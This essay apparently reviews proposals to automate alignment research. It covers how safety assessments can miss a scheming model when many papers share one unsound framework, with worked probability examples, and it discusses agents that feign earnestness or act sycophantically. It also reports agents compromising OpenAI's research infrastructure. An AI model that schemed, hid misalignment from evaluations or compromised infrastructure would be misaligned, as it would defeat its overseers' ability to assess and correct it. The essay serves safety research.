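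The evidence is stronger for some of these reasons than for others. Models do share mistakes, and volume is already a problem, since no one can carefully rerun 1,601 methods. But in both of Anthropic's experiments, people could follow the methods that agents invented, so arguments beyond human understanding are a concern for later models.

The argument leaves out that agents' errors could be easier to trace than people's if companies keep records of the agents' work and somebody reads them. A company can record every command an agent runs and rerun the agent from the same starting point. Human researchers leave much patchier records and can't redo their work under the same starting conditions. No study has compared the errors that remain in human and agent research on the same alignment questions, so the premise is plausible for some kinds of error but unproven overall.

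The concern would be more convincing if agents began to design the metrics as well as improve the scores, because a flaw in a metric affects every study that optimises for it. So far, agents don't seem ready for this. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's latest results, which include a task in which models designed new AI evaluations. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of these evaluations useful. This failure is easy to see for now, but the risk will be greater when the evaluations look useful and some of them are wrong.

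### Failures that people can learn from

Companies do learn from some alignment failures, which gives them a feedback loop, even if an alarming one. In July 2026 OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It temporarily shut down a service used for training and brought it back with many more restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its newest models intended for deployment while it strengthened its security and monitoring.

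The fourth premise is therefore too strong for current models, and Bowkis and colleagues partly accept this. They say misalignment in today's models is often easy to catch because the models state their intentions in their reasoning or do something obviously deceptive. The premise applies once a single failure could do irreversible harm. Before that point, researchers can predict how each new model will behave, release it with safeguards and find out where their predictions were wrong.

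The feedback will get worse as agents take over more of the judging from people. A record of accurate assessments of weak models would be useful, but someone would still have to judge whether the same methods work on a model that is better at evading them.

### Ten papers and one framework

To illustrate the problem of combining evidence, Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each suggest the next model isn't scheming. If the papers are independent, the chance of scheming is low. But they may all assume the same theory of why models behave as they do. If that theory is wrong, all ten papers could be wrong, even if the reasoning in each one is sound given the theory.

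They give no numbers, so here is a calculation with invented ones. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the new model is scheming. Each paper reports one test, and the model passes all ten. A paper's framework, meaning the theory that says why its test would expose a schemer, has a 10% chance of being unsound. The chance of passing a test is:

| | Sound framework | Unsound framework |
|---|---|---|
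| Safe model | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Scheming model | 0.3 | 0.9 |

An unsound framework makes the test useless, because both kinds of model pass equally often.

Assume first that each paper has its own framework, and that the frameworks are sound or unsound independently. A scheming model then passes an average test with probability

0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.36.

A safe model passes with probability 0.9, so each pass multiplies the odds of scheming by 0.36 / 0.9 = 0.4. The odds start at 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25. After ten passes they are

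0.25 × 0.4¹⁰ ≈ 0.000026,

which is a probability of about 0.003%.

Now assume that all ten papers share one framework. A scheming model passes all ten tests with probability

0.9 × 0.3¹⁰ + 0.1 × 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.035,

compared with 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.349 for a safe model. The ten passes together multiply the odds by about 0.1, which leaves them at 0.025, or a probability of 2.4%. This is roughly 900 times higher, although the ten papers report exactly the same results.

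| Papers, all reporting a pass | Chance of scheming, independent frameworks | Chance of scheming, one shared framework |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| 2 | 3.8% | 4.8% |
| 5 | 0.26% | 2.5% |
| 10 | 0.003% | 2.4% |
| 100 | Practically zero | 2.4% |

After about five papers with a shared framework, nearly all the remaining risk comes from the possibility that the framework is unsound, which another test of the same kind can't reduce. If research on the framework itself halves that possibility, from 10% to 5%, the chance of scheming falls to 1.2%. Dividing ten papers equally between two independent frameworks lowers the chance of scheming further, to 0.27%.

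A fixed discount on agents' papers fails. Suppose an assessor wrongly treats the papers as independent but gives each a tenth of its normal weight. After ten passes, the assessor estimates a 9.1% chance of scheming, which is too cautious. But agents can easily write a hundred papers, and after a hundred passes the estimate returns to 0.003%, while the correct answer is still 2.4%.

An assessor doesn't need to know exactly how the papers are related. Someone who is 90% sure that the frameworks are independent, and sees a 10% chance that all ten share one, should arrive at 0.25%, about a hundred times higher than the answer from assuming independence. The danger is that an assessor never considers the possibility of a shared framework. Bowkis and colleagues worry that some connections will be unknown and that connections can appear suddenly. For example, if a new model learned to manipulate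 its own training, every study that had assumed it couldn't would become unreliable at once.

When a company reuses an assessment framework for each new model, a long run of passes can be evidence that the framework is unsound. Suppose the framework has a 10% chance of being unsound, and the company uses it to assess ten generations of models, each with an independent 20% chance of scheming. All ten pass everything. If the framework is sound, this almost certainly means that none of the ten is scheming, which had only an 11% chance (0.8¹⁰) of happening. An unsound framework would pass all ten whether or not they were scheming. The ten passes therefore raise the chance that the framework is unsound from 10% to 51%, and there is a 45% chance that the company has deployed at least one schemer.

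If models kept passing tests for scheming, people would also conclude that scheming was rarer than they had thought, and they might well be right. But a long series of passes is much more reassuring if some models that do scheme have failed the same tests. Researchers therefore have good reason to keep checking the tests on models deliberately trained to scheme.

All these figures depend on the invented inputs, and real frameworks are rarely perfect or useless. They also partly overlap, so the right answer for a real set of papers will usually lie between the two columns.

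### Replacing judgement with benchmarks

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* contains the most direct reply to Bowkis and colleagues. Chen and colleagues consider this kind of work comparatively safe to automate because benchmarks, rather than human judgment, showed whether each fix worked.

This seems right for the question their agents had to answer, which was whether a method reduces a known fault. But showing that a model has fewer known faults doesn't show that it is safe to deploy. Scheming isn't among the ten faults, and people used their judgement to choose both the faults and the benchmarks.

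Chen and colleagues acknowledge where their approach stops working. Some faults have no benchmark, because they are new or were too minor in weaker models to measure. Others may appear only when an agent works for days, so testing one fix could take many long runs. Training with their own methods took half an hour. They worry that alignment would then improve more slowly than capabilities, where feedback is easier to get.

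One proposal is to train a model on the history of earlier models to predict which faults the next one will have. Another is to build a tool that turns a few transcripts of a new fault into a realistic evaluation. Both would give agents more to work on, but researchers can score a prediction only after the fault has appeared, and someone has to decide whether a generated evaluation measures the right thing.

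### Checking work that you couldn't have done

Another reply is that checking a solution is easier than producing one. People can recognise a good solution they would never have found, as Wen and colleagues did with their agents' methods.

This advantage is enormous for a formal proof and considerable for an experiment that someone can rerun, but it may be small for a conceptual argument. Clymer recalls that in 2021 people were confused about whether Eliezer Yudkowsky or Paul Christiano was right about how abruptly AI would surpass humans. Both sides made reasonable points, and people who followed the debate could judge them only by having an opinion about the answer. A commenter on Clymer's post had the same trouble with language models' work on mathematics and unusual algorithms. It looked so plausible that finding and fixing the mistakes seemed to take longer than starting from scratch.

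Better tools for evaluating AI work could help, and Carlsmith expects companies to invest in them because difficulties in evaluation also hold back capabilities research and other profitable uses. He cautions that the tools might arrive too late, and that a mistake in alignment could matter more than a mistake elsewhere. He also doubts that such tools can always make up for an evaluator's lack of expertise. It seems hard, for instance, to help an average online crowdworker evaluate new research in string theory.

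Models might do the checking themselves, but they seem least ready for conceptual work. In another of METR's tasks, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America.

### Garbage in, garbage out

Yudkowsky and John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, have a more basic objection to the plan. As Clymer summarises it, you want AI to do alignment research because you don't know how to do it yourself, so if you train the AI by grading its research, it will learn to repeat your own bad ideas in a form you find persuasive.

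Clymer proposes grading agents on how they reach their conclusions instead of on whether the conclusions sound right. Graders would check whether an agent revises its conclusions when the evidence changes and whether it identifies the important uncertainties. Developers would choose questions on which the graders have no strong opinion, such as how student loan policies affect university enrolment, and avoid questions like whether guns should be legal. They would train several agents under slightly different conditions to form a "parliament" of advisers. To decide whether to deploy a model, developers would have the advisers do the equivalent of many months of research, debate the results and give a joint answer.

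Developers would also have to test whether the method works. Clymer suggests leaving everything after 2020 out of the training data, then checking whether the agents rediscover important results and forecast later events better than people.

Graders don't need to know the truth in advance to reward good research practice. In the invented honesty experiment, a grader who didn't know whether the training worked could still reward an agent for reporting the refusals separately. But the grader would have to recognise this as good practice, and one who had never thought about refusals might prefer the tidier report with the 12% figure. Training on process therefore helps when people know good research practice better than they know the answer, which is often true of experiments but less clear for conceptual work.

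Agents could also learn to look as though they were weighing evidence without doing so. Clymer accepts this, and finds it plausible that models will be badly sycophantic by default. He claims only that good habits will carry over to harder tasks if the agents start out roughly as earnest as human researchers and stay that way. A commenter replied that agents trained not to look badly misaligned obviously won't look it, and that there are many messy states between earnest effort and plotting. The criticism is fair, because Clymer's argument depends heavily on the agents being earnest, which is hard to check.

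A parliament of advisers made from slightly different versions of one model is another weak point. Frontier models from different companies already share many mistakes, and versions of one model would probably share more. If ten advisers use the same framework, their unanimous vote is weaker evidence than ten independent votes, and the ten papers have the same problem.

Some of the disagreement disappears once we separate speeding up research from deferring to agents. A commenter on Clymer's post thought that AI which could complete week-long machine learning tasks, but had no interesting ideas, might speed up safety work by five to ten times. If agents take over a share f of the work and need almost no human time to do it, the work goes 1 / (1 − f) times faster, so agents would have to do 80% of the work for a fivefold speedup and 90% for a tenfold one. Another commenter doubted that such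 tasks make up that much of the work, partly because people have to understand the details of an experiment to learn from it. Whichever commenter is right, a company can get much of the benefit without asking an agent whether to deploy anything.

### Progress on tasks that are easy to check

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones, though they expect capabilities to keep improving quickly. Most tests of whether AI can automate AI research use tasks where success is easy to verify, and models have improved rapidly on those.

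Their own open-ended test is the study of two papers by Claude Opus 4.8 described earlier, so it adds no new evidence. METR is a different organisation, and its results support the same conclusion, although Newsroom America's summary doesn't specify how far short the models fell. Neither result shows that the gap is growing. To find out whether it is, researchers would have to repeat the open-ended tests on new models, as Kapoor and colleagues plan to do.

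Such a gap would affect the automation plan even if it stayed the same size. Agents would keep getting better at producing results while improving less at interpreting them. A company would have more and more experiments to combine into a safety assessment, but would combine them about as unreliably as before. Progress at combining results is also hard to measure, because the measurement relies on expert opinion, and Bowkis and colleagues argue that experts are unreliable on these tasks.

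Kapoor and colleagues treat alignment as one part of a portfolio of defences and consider society's resilience the most neglected part. This matters for plans to automate alignment research because a mistaken safety assessment does less damage if other defences can contain the model. Resilience would also give people more chances to learn from failures. But anyone who thinks a sufficiently capable model could overcome the other defences too can't rely on resilience alone.

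### Remedies and the failures they address

The proposed remedies address different parts of the problem, and most of them leave one of the judgements in place.

| Remedy | Failure it addresses | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Scalable oversight | People can't judge a difficult piece of work | Combining overlapping evidence |
| Training on easier tasks | Nobody can grade the hard task reliably | Showing that the skill carries over |
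| Replaying finished projects | Nobody knows how good agents' research judgement is | Questions whose answers nobody knows yet |
| Planted-error tests | Nobody knows what reviewers miss | Errors that nobody thinks of planting |
| Condensing many papers into a few | People can't read everything | Mistakes that all the papers share |

Scalable oversight covers methods that help people judge work they couldn't check alone. In debate, for instance, two models argue about a claim until they reach a step they disagree on, and a person judges that step. This works well for deductive arguments, where one false step is enough to defeat the conclusion. Bowkis and colleagues point out that a safety assessment instead combines overlapping probabilities, some of which are still matters of judgement. A judge could correctly approve each of the ten papers on scheming and still arrive at the 0.003% estimate.

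They suggest using a Bayesian belief network, a technique from safety engineering that maps how claims and evidence depend on one another. Drawing the map would force assessors to ask which of the ten papers rely on the same theory. The map can't include connections that nobody has noticed, but assessors could add a general allowance for them, as in the calculation.

Training on easier tasks relies on generalisation, where a skill learned in one setting carries over to another. In an example from Bowkis and colleagues, developers train a model to predict the results of existing honesty evaluations, hoping it will become good at designing an experiment that reveals dishonesty. If the existing evaluations measure honesty badly, the model learns to predict bad measurements. A model trained on the invented team's experiment would learn that the answer is 12%.

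Some people expect more reinforcement learning on verifiable tasks to improve judgement in general, and cite models' progress in writing as evidence. Bowkis and colleagues aren't convinced, because people can tell good writing from bad and so could train models on it directly. To trust generalisation, researchers would need either a theory that predicts when it happens or a way to grade the hard task. A commenter on Clymer's post added that the model would have to be unable to tell the exercises people can grade from the original research they can't, or it might learn to treat them differently.

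Researchers can test an agent against known answers by replaying finished projects. They give the agent the notes, code and meeting records up to some point in the middle of a project that finished after the model's training data ends, and ask it to continue. They then compare its decisions with the original team's and with what the project eventually found. Anthropic ran a small version of this when it tested Claude's suggestions at moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, though another Claude did the grading.

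Of the five remedies, this one seems the easiest to start now, since every research group has old projects. The main limitation is that a project can serve as a test only if someone knows how it turned out, so the tests will leave out the hardest alignment questions, which are about models that don't exist yet. Bowkis and colleagues also propose testing agents on forecasts of related events, which would directly measure whether they can combine overlapping evidence.

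Planted-error tests measure how well reviewers catch flaws. *Preparing for Automated Alignment* proposes giving safety researchers faulty outputs, or a faulty model, without telling them, and seeing whether they notice. If they miss fairly simple flaws, we shouldn't expect them to find complex ones, though they may also miss complex flaws after catching simple ones. The same post says that the research agenda "mostly doesn't work in its current form", but that a similar approach might. Bowkis and colleagues suggest a larger version, in which one team prompts an agent to hide errors in a collection of papers and another team looks for them with the help of agents.

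Most of the planted-error experiments described earlier put errors into individual papers. A test of aggregation would instead plant one false assumption in all ten papers and leave everything else correct. Reviewers would give a probability that the model is safe, as they would in a real assessment. If their confidence kept rising with the number of papers, they would be making the mistake Bowkis and colleagues fear, even if they found nothing wrong with any paper.

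The last remedy reduces how much people have to read. Bowkis and colleagues propose that an agent periodically produce a few new research outputs that capture what a large body of work has learned. A second agent would read only these outputs and try to predict the conclusions of the original papers. More accurate predictions would indicate a better condensed version. If an agent instead just picked the most important papers, people would have to trust its selection.

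The score rewards agreement with the original papers, whether or not they were right, so a mistake they all share would survive. In the example with one shared framework, condensing a hundred papers into three would leave the chance of scheming at about 2.4%. But people could read three papers carefully enough to notice that they all rest on the same theory, and would be less tempted to count the same evidence a hundred times.
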